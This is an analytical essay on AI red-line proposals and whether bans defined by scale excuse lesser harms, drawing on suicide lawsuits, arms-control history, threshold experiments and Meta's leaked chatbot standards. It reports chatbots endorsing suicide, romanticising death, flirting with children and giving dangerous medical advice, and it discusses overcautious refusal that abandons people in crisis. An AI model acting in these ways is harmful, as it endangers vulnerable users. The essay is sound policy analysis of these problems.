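In a hypothetical case, a 30-year-old man who has had suicidal thoughts for years talks to a general-purpose chatbot most evenings for several months, knowing that it is an AI. It often urges him to contact a crisis line, but in a few replies it agrees that wanting to die is reasonable. He dies by suicide. Nobody else is hurt, and the chatbot is no more persuasive than an ordinary person.

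The table shows how three lines from the Athens Roundtable and four of the Global Call's examples would apply to his death. All seven are proposals. The Athens lines attracted notable support in the discussion groups but not full consensus. The annex entry names an unacceptable risk but doesn't state a prohibition, so the table shows how it would apply if drafters turned it into one.

| Proposed line | Source | What it turns on | Does it cover the man's death? |
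|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems must not guide, encourage or reinforce ideas of self-harm, suicide or harm to others | The Future Society, main text | Conduct | Yes, because of the few replies that endorsed his wish to die |
| AI systems must not cause society-wide mental health crises | The Future Society, annex | Scale | No |
| Nobody may release a system that can shift beliefs or create attachments so widely that it threatens the autonomy of a large proportion of users | The Future Society, main text | Capability and scale | No |
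| Nobody may deploy a system that out-persuades human experts and is used to manipulate large populations at once | Global Call for AI Red Lines | Capability and scale | No |
| Nobody may use AI for hidden or manipulative interactions with minors | Global Call for AI Red Lines | Conduct and the user's age | No, because he was an adult |
| Nobody may use AI to make people believe they are talking to a human | Global Call for AI Red Lines | Conduct | No, because he knew it was an AI system |
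| Nobody may deploy a system that helps to develop weapons of mass destruction | Global Call for AI Red Lines | Capability | No |

Only the first line covers him. If he had been fifteen, the line on minors might have covered him too, provided a regulator judged the replies manipulative. The Future Society gives the example of prompts that encourage children to hide their conversations from their caregivers. The Raines allege something similar, that ChatGPT isolated their son.

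The first two rows come from the same document and concern the same kind of harm. In the main text, AI systems are "strictly prohibited from guiding, encouraging, or reinforcing ideas" of self-harm. The rule emphasises minors, the elderly and other vulnerable people, but it protects everyone and sets no minimum number of people harmed. The annex, a short summary of the risks in each area, refers to "society-wide mental health crises" and lists self-harm as an example. The man's death therefore crosses the line in the main text but falls far below the one in the annex.

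Whoever condensed the discussion into an annex probably did not mean to exclude him. Even in the main text, the participants were partly concerned with totals, warning that encouragement of self-harm could lead to significant rises in civilian casualties. But summaries are read more widely than the documents they summarise, and a diplomat who took only the annex into a negotiation would start from wording that leaves the man out.

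Anyone enforcing the annex's wording would have to decide how many people must be harmed before the line is crossed, which is the question Cizem recalled from Athens. Under the main text's wording, the question doesn't arise because the chatbot crosses the line with its first encouraging reply, even if the user survives.

### Why the objection is strongest against scale lines

A red line set by scale, such as a minimum number of deaths or of people manipulated, makes a single death look like a smaller amount of the harm it forbids. Its drafters had to choose a number greater than one, and a bereaved parent can fairly ask why they did. The drafters may have a good answer, for example that governments would not agree to a lower number.

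Not every "no" in the table supports the objection. Nobody is likely to think that a ban on AI that helps build weapons of mass destruction implies anything about suicide, and the rule against posing as a human excludes the man's case only because the chatbot didn't pose as one. The objection applies mainly to the annex's wording and the two lines on mass persuasion, because each covers psychological influence but only when there is a great deal of it.

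Haimes worried that no red line covered self-harm. The first line in the table, the Athens wording, would cover self-harm if governments adopted it, so almost none of his version of the objection applies to that line.

Conduct lines still leave out some deaths. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit by the parents of a woman with epilepsy. They allege that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence when it designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medication that kept their daughter alive. If that is what happened, a line on self-harm wouldn't cover her death, because nobody encouraged her to harm herself.

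An objector could then say that by banning encouragement of suicide, governments had accepted fatal medical advice. ARTICLE 19 worried about this kind of gap, but the argument is weaker than the one about numerical thresholds. Readers can easily see that a rule about suicide leaves out medication because that is a different subject. If a rule applied only from fifty suicides, governments would need to explain why it left out forty-nine.

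### What a regulator would have to prove

Conduct lines also avoid much of the difficulty of proving causation. A regulator enforcing the Athens wording would have to show what the chatbot wrote and that it amounted to encouragement, but not that the man would otherwise have lived.

Under such a rule, OpenAI's claim in the Raine case that ChatGPT didn't cause the death would be irrelevant, though it may decide a suit for damages. The more than 100 messages urging Adam to seek help might reduce a penalty, but any reply that encouraged him would still break the rule. OpenAI's point about his earlier suicidal thoughts might even count against the company, because the Athens wording emphasises vulnerable people.

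It is still hard to prove that an AI system has crossed a red line defined by its effects. The Future Society reports that participants at the Athens Roundtable considered it difficult both to define "material" manipulation and to prove that an AI system caused a particular psychological harm. Such effects vary from person to person and often appear late. Several participants feared that regulators may never deal with some systemic harms if they accept the industry's demand for quantifiable evidence before they act.

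Severity lines have the same weakness. The rule "AI systems must not cause a death" would cover the woman with epilepsy as well as the man, but a regulator could enforce it only after somebody had died, and would then face an argument about whether that person would have died anyway. "AI systems must not encourage suicide" is a narrower rule, but a regulator could enforce it while the user was still alive.

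Even if a regulator found that ChatGPT had crossed a conduct line, the families in San Francisco would normally still have to prove that OpenAI caused their loss before they could get compensation from it.

### Which replies count as encouragement

The difficulty with conduct lines is deciding which conduct to forbid. Hardly anyone would defend a chatbot that tells a suicidal person to go ahead. But the word "reinforce" in the Athens wording covers much more, because a sympathetic reply can reinforce suicidal thoughts without recommending anything.

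The case of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026, shows how hard the judgement could be. According to The San Francisco Focal, his family alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor after he mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius, the Roman emperor and Stoic, and that it introduced existential ideas unprompted and romanticised death when writing about the Stoics. A teacher could discuss the Stoics' attitude to death without doing anything wrong. The family's complaint is about the effect of such talk, over many sessions, on a boy who had begun to speak of suicide, and no single sentence may have crossed a red line.

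Context matters because a person's risk can change quickly. Saltz and Leibowicz describe a spectrum that runs from self-injury without any wish to die, through passive thoughts of being dead, to active planning and an attempt. People can move along it in either direction, sometimes within one conversation, so a reply that is harmless at the start could be reckless by the end. They may state their intentions openly, or they may only say that they feel like a burden or cut off from other people.

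Other allegations concern what a chatbot fails to do. The eight states' complaints include "failing to discourage" suicide among the harms, as well as promoting it and assisting with it. The Habib family likewise alleges that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted the emergency services. A prohibition on encouragement covers promotion, and probably assistance under the word "guiding", but it doesn't obviously cover a failure to act. To cover that, governments would have to impose a duty to respond well, and there is less agreement on what that duty should contain.

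Clinicians have a duty of care, with legal limits on when and how they must act. AI developers have no equivalent consensus. Saltz and Leibowicz list points on which the industry has not agreed, including how to recognise suicidal thoughts, how to reply appropriately and when to bring in a human service. Each laboratory has been working out answers largely in isolation, partly because of competition and legal caution. A red line against encouraging suicide could be set before these questions are settled, because it requires agreement only on the clearest cases.

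### When a restriction cuts people off from support

The Habib family faults ChatGPT for continuing the conversation, but Saltz and Leibowicz warn that ending one may also be harmful. They write that a chatbot in effect abandons a person in crisis if it cuts them off when it could have helped. A company trying to avoid crossing a red line could easily make this mistake, because the simplest way to avoid encouraging suicide is to refuse to discuss it.

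Refusal conflicts with an established approach to prevention. Some crisis services use a framework that members of the public can also learn, QPR ("question, persuade, refer"). Someone trained in it asks directly whether a person is thinking of hurting themselves, tries to persuade them to accept help and then refers them to it. One person whom Saltz and Leibowicz consulted wondered whether a chatbot could do this, as a gateway to care rather than a substitute for it. A chatbot that ended the conversation at the first mention of suicide couldn't go on to persuade the person to accept help or refer them to it.

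Sending everyone to a hotline isn't a complete answer either. Some people who have been through a crisis avoid hotlines because they fear being held in a psychiatric ward against their will. Others belong to minorities at greater risk of police violence, and a hotline may call the police if it judges the danger imminent. These people may be willing to talk only to a chatbot or to someone else who has been suicidal.

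A broad rule could be especially harmful to peer support, which depends on people who have been suicidal talking frankly to others who still are. A remark like "I've felt exactly that, and it made sense to me at the time" can persuade somebody to keep talking, but screening software could mistake it for reinforcement. The Athens line restricts only AI systems, so it wouldn't forbid a person from making the remark. But if a support forum used an AI system to moderate messages, or offered a chatbot modelled on a peer supporter, an overcautious company could still block such remarks.

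The Future Society reports that some participants at the Athens Roundtable wanted strict bans to protect children, while others warned that overly broad restrictions could violate children's rights to free expression and association, or stop them from learning to cope in a world full of AI. A teenager who can't talk to a parent about suicidal thoughts might lose more from a blanket ban than one who can.

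This criticism is largely a prediction about how companies would behave. It is a stronger objection to broad wording than to the red line itself, because a chatbot can discuss suicide, ask about it and express sympathy without endorsing it. The prediction is still plausible, because companies face more legal risk from encouragement than from refusal. If a chatbot encourages someone who then dies, the family may find the logs and sue, whereas if it turns that person away, the logs may contain very little evidence.

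### How numbers return through enforcement

A conduct line has no written threshold, but a regulator may end up setting one when applying it. Suppose that 1.2 million people a week show signs of suicidal planning in conversations with a chatbot, as OpenAI's estimate implied. If the chatbot sent even one reply encouraging suicide to 0.1% of them, that would be 1,200 people a week.

Red lines are supposed to hold under any circumstances. If the regulator applied the Athens wording literally, it would have to withdraw the chatbot after its first bad reply, and probably every other general-purpose chatbot soon afterwards. If it instead accepted one failure in a thousand, an objector could ask about the 1,200 people just as Haimes asked about one person.

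Under Global Partners Digital's test, red lines are for harms that no safeguard can fix. Encouragement of self-harm looks like a fault that better training and design can reduce, so the test would leave it to ordinary safety regulation. That would bring back the situation Haimes described, with red lines for catastrophes but none that covers what happened to the man in the example.

A better answis to separate whether a company has broken the rule from what the consequences should be. The law forbids every murder, and it does not tolerate the ones that the police fail to prevent. Similarly, each of the 1,200 replies could count as a breach, and the regulator could use the failure rate to decide whether the company must correct the model, pay a fine or withdraw the product. The regulator would need to see the failures to do this. The Future Society recommends mandatory monitoring after release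 for systems with many users, because these harms build up over repeated conversations and a model's behaviour can change after testing.

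## Whether bans make people more tolerant of what they leave out

People who read a ban as permitting the harms it leaves out don't necessarily become more tolerant of those harms. They may still be as appalled as before by a death linked to a chatbot.

### The comparison that would show it

Let $A_1(h)$ be how acceptable people find an act that does harm $h$ when there is a red line at the threshold $t$. Let $A_0(h)$ be how acceptable the same people would find it if there were no red line. For an act below the threshold, the permissive effect is the difference:

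$$E(h) = A_1(h) - A_0(h), \qquad h < t$$

The objection holds only if $E(h)$ is greater than zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of people would tolerate a chatbot's part in a suicide if there were no red line, and 30% would tolerate it after governments banned AI systems that kill thousands. The permissive effect would be ten percentage points. If 20% would tolerate it either way, there would be no effect, and if only 15% would tolerate it after the ban, the ban would have made people stricter.

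People living under a ban on systems that kill thousands will condemn such a system more harshly than one that kills a single person, but they would do that without the ban, so the comparison doesn't show the ban's effect. Comparing attitudes before and after a ban is better but still unreliable, because governments often pass bans after a scandal, which may itself change attitudes. The cleanest method is to tell a randomly chosen group about a ban, then ask everyone about the same act, one the ban doesn't cover. Researchers can't do this with the history of arms control, where most of the real examples come from.

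### Nuclear weapons and the Gulf War

In *The Nuclear Taboo*, the political scientist Nina Tannenwald (1999) described permissive effects as part of her study of why no country has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945. She argued that fear of retaliation can't fully explain this, since nuclear powers also held back against enemies without nuclear weapons. She thought part of the explanation was a taboo, a shared belief that using nuclear weapons first is wrong.

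The nuclear taboo's main effect is restraint, but it also sorts weapons into unacceptable "weapons of mass destruction" and ordinary "conventional" ones. Tannenwald thought this sorting had side effects, whether or not anyone intended them. Taboos "selectively divert our normative gaze", she wrote. People watching for the forbidden weapon may therefore look less closely at the others.

Her example is the 1991 war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, in which American leaders hardly considered using nuclear weapons. When the defence secretary asked about nuclear options, Colin Powell, the country's most senior military officer, recalled answering "Let's not even think about nukes." President George H. W. Bush decided before the war that the United States would not respond to an Iraqi chemical attack with nuclear or chemical weapons.

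Yet the American-led coalition dropped about 250,000 tons of conventional bombs in 43 days. It destroyed much of Iraq's electricity and water infrastructure, and many civilians later died of infectious disease or from lack of food, clean water and medical care. The coalition also used fuel-air explosives, which military officials had compared to a small nuclear explosion when they feared Iraq might use them. According to Tannenwald, people explaining why the United States didn't need nuclear weapons said that conventional forces could do equivalent damage without the moral drawbacks, and seldom said that nuclear weapons were too destructive.

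The nuclear taboo is the best historical parallel to Haimes's worry. People justify the taboo by how destructive nuclear weapons are, but it coexisted with a willingness to cause similar destruction by other means. Some reports at the time suggested that small nuclear weapons would, in some circumstances, have killed fewer people than the conventional weapons needed to win.

It is weaker as evidence that the taboo caused the willingness. Tannenwald tested whether the taboo restrained American leaders by comparing four wars, but she discussed permissive effects mainly in one, and had no comparison with a world in which nuclear weapons carried no stigma. It seems unlikely that the United States would have bombed Iraq less heavily in that world. American bombers burned much of Tokyo in March 1945, killing tens of thousands of people in a night, before anyone had used a nuclear weapon or there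 was any taboo to divert attention from conventional bombing.

Vietnam, another of Tannenwald's cases, also fits the theory badly. Richard Nixon wrote that he had considered either using nuclear weapons or bombing North Vietnam's dikes, and had rejected both because of the uproar that would follow. The taboo didn't cover dikes, but he expected outrage anyway. In the autumn of 1969 he cancelled Operation Duck Hook, a plan for a massive, mostly conventional escalation, after huge public protests. But public outrage didn't stop the United States from dropping the equivalent, in explosive power, of dozens of Hiroshima bombs on Vietnam.

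Tannenwald later wrote in *Stigmatizing the Bomb* that the taboo had also widened to cover all nuclear weapons, not just large bombs. Some American decision-makers once thought it plausible to use small nuclear weapons on the battlefield in a limited war, but this has become practically unthinkable.

The taboo inspired by Hiroshima led people to condemn even a small nuclear weapon used against soldiers in a desert, though it does far less harm than the destruction of a city. The permission objection predicts the opposite, that the taboo would make the small weapon look tolerable. But the taboo did not spread to non-nuclear weapons such as fuel-air explosives. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *What Is the Nuclear Taboo and Is Putin About to Break It?* argues that states strengthen the taboo when they keep a clear line between nuclear and conventional weapons.

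If AI red lines developed in the same way, a ban on manipulating whole populations might in time make people less tolerant of a system that manipulates one customer, because both are manipulation. There would be less reason to expect the ban to change what people think about a chatbot's bad medical advice.

### Chemical weapons in Syria

The phrase "red line" is now closely linked to Syria. In August 2012, more than a year into the civil war there, President Barack Obama said that moving or using chemical weapons would cross a red line for the United States. By the following summer, the United Nations put the death toll at more than 100,000, nearly all killed by conventional weapons. On 21 August 2013, an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, outside Damascus. The United States threatened to bomb Syria and, in September, agreed with Russia on a plan for Syria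 to give up its chemical arsenal, but the conventional war continued for years.

Obama had declined to intervene in Syria for more than a year before he mentioned chemical weapons, so American tolerance of the conventional killing came before the red line. A Syrian whose family died under shellfire could still reasonably ask why those deaths had not produced a similar crisis. But both kinds of killing took place under the same red line, so comparing the responses to them doesn't show how the United States would have responded to the shelling if Obama had never drawn one.

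The red line might have done harm in another way, by suggesting to the Syrian government that it could go on shelling cities without provoking an American attack. That signal about American intentions could have encouraged the shelling even if nobody had come to think it was more acceptable.

### Whether the laws of war made war respectable

The laws of war are a much broader set of limits, and critics have long accused them of making whatever they allow seem respectable. *The Legitimation of Violence* (Jochnick and Normand, 1994), a critical history of these laws, made this accusation. Like Tannenwald, Jochnick and Normand turned to the Gulf War, which they said had a reputation as one of the cleanest and most legal wars in history. That reputation persisted despite evidence of disastrous long-term consequences for Iraqi civilians.

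A more recent version of the argument concerns what people discuss. Lawyers distinguish the rules on whether a state may go to war (*jus ad bellum*) from the rules on how it may fight (*jus in bello*). An article in the New Statesman (2026) argues that in the days after Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, American leaders talked almost entirely about the rules on how to fight. President Joe Biden said that he and the Israeli prime minister had discussed the need to obey the laws of war. According to the article, whether the assault on Gaza should happen and when it must end were not under discussion.

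If that is right, rules on conduct can have a permissive effect by displacing debate about whether to attack at all, even if they persuade no one that lawful killing is good. But it is hard to know what the leaders would have said if there had been no laws of war. They might have debated whether Israel should attack, or they might have supported the attack without mentioning civilians.

Some critics point to the historical record. *The Dismal History of the Laws of War* (2011) cites the legal scholar Paul Kahn's observation that rules of war multiplied in the twentieth century just as warfare became more destructive than ever. But industrial technology could explain both trends, because it made weapons deadlier and the resulting slaughter gave governments a reason to write more rules.

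Some of the evidence on the other side comes from surveys. Wallace's *Condemning or Condoning the Perpetrators?* examined surveys from several countries that were at war or had recently been, and found that people with more exposure to the laws of war were less likely to support wartime abuses. Bell (2024), writing for the International Committee of the Red Cross in *Can IHL training influence military conduct in war*, reviewed surveys of the US Army and concluded that training in these laws can make soldiers more restrained in their behaviour as well as their attitudes.

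These findings count against the idea that the laws of war make people callous in general. They don't answer the narrower permission objection, which concerns what the law allows. Training could make a soldier less willing to shoot a prisoner but more comfortable destroying a power station that is a lawful target. A survey about abuses would detect only the first change. Wallace's result is also a correlation, and people who already hate wartime abuses may be more inclined to learn the rules against them.

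The historian John Fabian Witt probably gives the fairest summary of the dispute in *Oh, the Humanity*, his review of Samuel Moyn's *Humane*. Moyn's book criticises the effort to make war more humane. Witt calls the history of the laws of war both a confession of weakness and an extraordinary accomplishment, and considers containing the power of states even at the margins "no small feat".

### What happens to people's judgements at a legal threshold

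Experiments can vary the rule while keeping everything else the same, which history can't. The most relevant ones concern laws with numerical thresholds. In *Law and Norms*, Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger (2021) asked whether people judge an act much more harshly once it is just over a legal limit.

In one study, people in Britain read short descriptions of someone's behaviour in which one number varied. For example, a shopkeeper sold alcohol to a youth who was either a month over 18 or a month under. Each participant saw only one version of each story. The harm in the two cases is practically identical, so a sudden drop in approval at exactly 18 probably comes from the law.

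Participants rated the behaviour on a four-point scale from "very socially appropriate" to "very socially inappropriate". The researchers offered many of them a chance of a £30 bonus for matching the most common answer, to measure what they thought society approved of and not just their own opinions. The main experiment had 1,248 participants, drawn from students and the general population.

Lane and colleagues scored the answers from +1 for the most favourable to −1 for the least, so neighbouring answers were about 0.67 apart. The table shows how much lower the average rating was for the version just outside the law than for the version just inside it. The ranges cover the different British samples and ways of asking.

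| Law | Just legal and just illegal | Fall in average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Selling alcohol to a young person | 18 years 1 month; 17 years 11 months | 0.86 to 1.10 |
| Bringing undeclared cash into the country | €100 below and €100 above the €10,000 limit | 0.86 to 0.97 |
| Age of consent | 1 month above and 1 month below 16 | 0.74 to 0.96 |
| Drink driving | 0.079% and 0.081% blood alcohol | 0.38 to 0.61 |
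| Speeding on a motorway | 69 mph and 71 mph | 0.27 to 0.78 |

For alcohol, cash and the age of consent, crossing the limit lowered ratings by about one and a half points on the four-point scale, while changes of the same size on one side of the limit made hardly any difference.

To check whether any number in the story would have had this effect, the researchers told 1,554 more people about an alternative limit with no legal force, such as a petition to raise the motorway speed limit to 75 mph. In seven of ten tests, they found no significant sudden change in ratings at the alternative limit. In one of the other three, ratings rose after the limit instead of falling. Only one test, on drink driving, produced a fall as large as the one at the legal limit.

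A further experiment with 2,767 people suggested why the law matters. Participants thought that someone who had barely broken the law was less likely to return excess change or keep a promise to a friend than someone who had barely stayed within it. The researchers also found jumps among 248 students in China, though for a different mix of laws. The published version, Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger (2023), covered about 7,000 people and added the United States.

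### Why a jump doesn't prove a permissive effect

An objector could take these results as proof that legal limits make the acts below them look acceptable. But the experiments measured the gap between the two sides of a limit, and the gap could come from either side. If approval would have changed smoothly without the law, then $A_0$ is practically the same just below and just above the threshold, and the jump $J$ splits into two parts:

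$$J = \underbrace{\left[A_1(t^-) - A_0(t)\right]}_{\text{more approval just below}} + \underbrace{\left[A_0(t) - A_1(t^+)\right]}_{\text{less approval just above}}$$

$t^-$ means just below the threshold and $t^+$ just above it. The first bracket is the permissive effect for acts just below the threshold. The second is the extra condemnation that lawmakers want for acts the ban covers.

Suppose the jump is 1.0. The law might have left opinion of legal sales unchanged and lowered opinion of illegal ones by 1.0, or raised the first by 0.4 and lowered the second by 0.6. It could also have made people stricter about both, by 0.2 and 1.2. All three would produce the same jump, and distinguishing them would require a comparison group that judged the acts without any law.

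Lane and colleagues include a no-law benchmark in their mathematical model but not in their experiments. In the model, observers infer people's character from what they are willing to do. A shopkeeper who sells to someone just under the limit risks a fine and a criminal record for the same small profit as on a legal sale, so observers conclude that he cares unusually little about the harm. Selling to someone just over the limit carries no such risk, so observers judge that shopkeeper exactly as they would without the law. The whole jump in disapproval at the limit therefore comes from condemnation of the illegal sale, and the permissive effect is zero.

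That result depends partly on how the researchers built the model. For instance, they hold fixed what strangers think of a person with no criminal conviction. So the model shows that a large jump can occur without any permissive effect, but not that this happened in the experiments.

Some of the ratings count more directly against the objection. In every sample, participants rated some legal acts as inappropriate, so they weren't simply treating the law as a guide to what is acceptable. But the instructions told them that an act could be inappropriate without being illegal. The first few stories also gave them practice in making this distinction, unlike a headline about an AI red line.

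The experiments also tested only acts close to a limit. Lane and colleagues point out that a law may affect opinions of acts further from it. They suggest that drivers might accept 74 mph when the limit is 70 but object to it if the limit were 65. This is a guess, but it illustrates how a lax limit could make people more tolerant of a whole range of behaviour. If a red line applied from a thousand deaths, a single death would be far below it, and the size of the jump in opinion at a thousand would be little evidence of how people saw the single death.

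### Experiments that compare a rule with no rule

A few economic experiments do include a condition with no rule. They test minimum requirements, such as a minimum donation or a minimum wage. The worry there is that people will stop doing more than the rule requires, which is close to the worry that banning the worst conduct will weaken the motive to avoid lesser harms.

The result most favourable to the objection comes from Abraham, Glejtková and Krčál (2025), in *The hidden costs of imposing minimum contributions to a global public good*. Participants received money and decided how much of it to spend on offsetting carbon emissions. At first they could give any amount, and then they chose again under two rules, one requiring at least 10% of the money and the other at least 30%. Each person knew that two others would see their photograph beside their contribution, so there was some social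 pressure to be generous.

The 30% minimum raised total giving, but the 10% minimum reduced it. Under both rules, people who had voluntarily given more than the minimum now gave less, and those who had given less now gave only the minimum. The low minimum did worse because it forced few people to give more, while many generous people cut back.

A red line set at catastrophe resembles the 10% minimum because most AI companies already take more care than a ban on killing thousands would require. If these companies reacted as the generous participants did, they would drop some of the care they now take voluntarily, while the ban would make the most reckless companies only slightly more careful.

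This result warrants caution. Everyone made the free choice first, so part of the fall may have come from choosing a second time. People who gave an unusually large amount once would also tend to give less the next time, with or without a minimum. And the generous participants may not have become more tolerant of meanness. Abraham and colleagues found that these participants overestimated how far the others in their group would cut back, and suggest that this pessimism partly caused the drop.

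Other experiments are less discouraging. Abraham and colleagues cite earlier laboratory games in which minimums of 25% to 35% raised total contributions, and one in which a 10% minimum neither raised nor lowered them. *Mandatory minimum contributions, heterogeneous endowments and voluntary public-good provision* describes a game in which participants started with different amounts of money. Its results suggest that a required minimum can act as a norm for how much people should give.

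Danz, Engelmann and Kübler (2020), in *Do Legal Standards Affect Ethical Concerns of Consumers?*, tested a rule by introducing it for some people and removing it for others. They put 640 people into groups of five, each with one consumer, two firms and two workers. The firms set prices and wages, and the consumer decided how many units to buy from each firm. The workers made no decisions and earned only their wage, so they depended on the others' sense of fairness.

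Half the groups started without a minimum wage and got one after 20 rounds. The other half started with one and lost it. Splitting the earnings equally required a wage of 10 points per unit, but the minimum was either 3 or 6, so a firm could obey the rule and still treat its worker badly.

Without a minimum wage, many consumers sometimes paid more than they had to, either by splitting their purchases so that both workers earned something or by buying everything from a more expensive firm that paid a higher wage. They showed less of this concern for fairness once a minimum wage was introduced, even after Danz and colleagues accounted for the changes in prices and wages. Some of the concern returned when the minimum wage was abolished.

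This is about as close as any experiment on this question has come to showing a permissive effect with a proper comparison. A legal standard weakened consumers' concern about wages above it. Yet workers were better off with the standard, because it raised average wages by more than the lost concern reduced them. Removing it hurt them, even though consumers began to care more.

So a permissive effect can be real without making the rule a mistake. But the objection is stronger in one respect when applied to AI red lines. In the experiment, the workers who lost consumers' concern also gained the minimum wage. A red line against AI-assisted massacres protects the people who might die in a massacre, while any loss of concern would affect someone like the man who talks to a chatbot about suicide, who may get very little from the ban.

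### Penalties and permissive rulings

People often cite a better-known experiment to argue that rules can backfire. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini studied parents who came late to collect their children from day care. The Fines and Fees Justice Center's *A Fine Is A Price* describes ten private centres in Haifa, Israel, six of which introduced a fine while four served as a comparison. Late arrivals increased significantly at the centres with the fine, and they didn't fall when the centres dropped it.

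The usual explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, and the fine turned lateness into a service they could buy. This is a kind of permission, but for the act the rule penalised, whereas the permission objection is about acts a rule leaves out. The Haifa result would matter more if governments enforced a red line with small fines, since a company might then treat crossing it as a business expense.

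It is also unclear how general the Haifa result is. In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues turned the study into a survey in which people read about a similar day-care centre. People expected less lateness when there were fines, and the researchers didn't find the change in moral attitudes that the original explanation requires. This weakens the Haifa result but doesn't refute it, because people may act differently from how they answer a survey.

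The idea that express permission changes attitudes has better experimental support. In *Shaping societal norms*, Chen and Yeh hired people to type up news reports of American court decisions on obscenity, randomly assigning them either progressive or conservative decisions. Reading about the progressive decisions made people's sexual attitudes more liberal and changed their view of what others found acceptable, but did not change the behaviour they reported.

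The progressive rulings gave strong permission, so the experiment is much more relevant to exceptions, such as those for live facial recognition in the EU's AI Act, than to harms that a red line never mentions. It suggests that groups campaigning against those exceptions are right to worry about public attitudes as well as the law.

### How far this applies to AI

Tannenwald observed that permissive effects tend to go with highly developed norms. By 1991, Americans had spent decades learning to see nuclear weapons as uniquely terrible. Few people have heard of any particular AI red line, so these red lines are unlikely to be diverting much attention from other harms yet.

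Legal thresholds may also have less influence when the harm comes from AI. Lane and colleagues generally found smaller jumps among people who thought that someone could break the law by accident or that the authorities would struggle to measure the offence. Both are often true of harm from AI. A developer seldom intends a chatbot to encourage suicide, and manipulation is harder to measure than a driver's speed. A threshold for such harms might therefore do less to stigmatise conduct above it and, for the same reason, less to excuse conduct below it.

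Lane and colleagues assume that similar acts do similar amounts of harm, but they note that this may not hold between doing no harm to a bystander and doing some. Even without a treaty, most people see a large moral difference between no deaths and one death. A treaty that applied from a thousand deaths would have to weaken that view before anybody became more tolerant of the first death.

A direct test would be fairly simple. It should use a harm on which people have no settled opinion, because a permissive effect is more likely there than in cases of suicide. Researchers could randomly assign people to read either a news story about a new international ban on AI systems that manipulate whole populations or a similar story that mentions no ban. Everyone would then judge whether a company acted acceptably when its chatbot persuaded one lonely customer to spend her savings on it, and whether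 the government should investigate. The second question is needed because, if the objection is right, bans reduce pressure to prevent such harms as well as making opinions of them milder. If the people who had read about the ban were more forgiving, that would support Haimes's worry, which currently lacks such evidence. They might instead be angrier, having just learned that governments regard manipulation by AI as a serious danger.

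## How limits become permissions inside companies

Staff at AI companies may come to treat a red line as permission to release anything that falls below it. An experiment on public attitudes would not detect this.

A limit could become a permission in this way. A company sets a written rule that its chatbot must never give a certain kind of reply. The people who build and test the chatbot then have to approve or reject many replies that are close to the forbidden kind. They ask for guidance, so somebody writes examples of acceptable and unacceptable replies. From then on, the examples serve as the specification. Reviewers mark replies against them, engineers train the model to earn good marks, and the manager who decides on the release checks those marks. A reply that passes gets no further attention. An engineer who wants to spend a week improving it has to explain why, since it already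 meets the standard.

Writing the limit down makes users worse off only if effort falls at that last step. Effort might fall if careful engineers react to a low minimum as Abraham and colleagues' generous donors did. But the company may also have decided to tolerate the harm before anyone wrote the limit, so that the document only records the decision. To tell which happened, one has to ask what the staff would have done without a written limit.

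### Meta's standards for its chatbots

In August 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". It defined which replies staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when they built and trained the chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Meta's legal, public-policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it.

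The standards allowed a chatbot to hold romantic or sensual conversations with a child. It could describe a child as attractive, and one reply the standards deemed acceptable praised the body of a shirtless eight-year-old. The limit barred it from describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. A reviewer who looked up that rule would learn what to reject, but also to pass replies that would horrify most parents.

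The rules on violent images worked similarly. If a user asked for a picture of a man disembowelling a woman, Meta's system could show him threatening her with a chainsaw, but not attacking her. It could show an old man being hurt as long as the picture showed no death or gore. In these examples the limit has become a target, because the user gets something close to the most violent picture the rule allows.

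The staff who wrote the standards could and sometimes did choose a response well within a limit. When a user asked for a topless picture of the singer Taylor Swift covering her breasts with her hands, the standards suggested a picture of her holding an enormous fish instead.

The document also included a disclaimer that the standards didn't necessarily reflect "ideal or even preferable" replies. Russell and his co-authors attached a similar disclaimer to their red lines. But a disclaimer does little to help a contractor who can mark a reply only as acceptable or unacceptable. A barely tolerable reply then gets the same mark as a good one, and a model trained on those marks can't learn the difference.

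Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. After Reuters asked about it, the company removed the passages that allowed chatbots to flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the examples "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which he said already prohibited content that sexualises children. He admitted that enforcement had been inconsistent. Meta had not revised some other passages that Reuters had raised, and it declined to share the new version. If Stone was right about the policies, the document that guided training permitted what they prohibited.

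An advocate quoted by Common Dreams called the arrangement "a system designed to normalize inappropriate interactions with minors". The evidence doesn't show that anyone designed it for that purpose, but somebody at Meta did decide to let chatbots flirt with children. Engadget's *Meta has introduced revised guardrails for its AI chatbots* describes later guidelines, obtained by Business Insider, that still list acceptable and unacceptable content but bar romantic roleplay with minors. Since Meta changed the rule without changing the format, the format alone can't explain why the company had allowed the flirting.

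Documents from a lawsuit by New Mexico also suggest that the tolerance came from Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. They show that he approved minors' access to chatbot companions that safety staff had warned were capable of sexual interactions, according to Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026). Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* reports that he opposed explicit conversations with minors but rejected parental controls. Meta said the state's account was inaccurate and relied on selective information, according to IBTimes UK's *Zuckerberg Overruled His Own Safety Experts to Keep 'Romantic' AI Chatbots Online*. Bloomberg Law's *New Mexico AG Slams Meta’s Threat to Exit Over Age Verification* (2026) reports that New Mexico later won a jury verdict that Meta had violated consumer-protection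 law.

Zuckerberg allegedly drew a firm line against explicit talk but had little interest in safeguards against lesser harms, which looks like an example of the permission objection. But one employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls", so the line hadn't made them complacent. Zuckerberg could also have rejected the controls without any such line.

The document probably did change what the contractors accepted. Most people would reject a chatbot reply that flirted with a child unless they had instructions to accept it. But those instructions came from the list of acceptable replies, not from the prohibition beside it. A document with only the prohibition would have left the contractors to judge all other replies for themselves.

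### Anthropic and the Department of War

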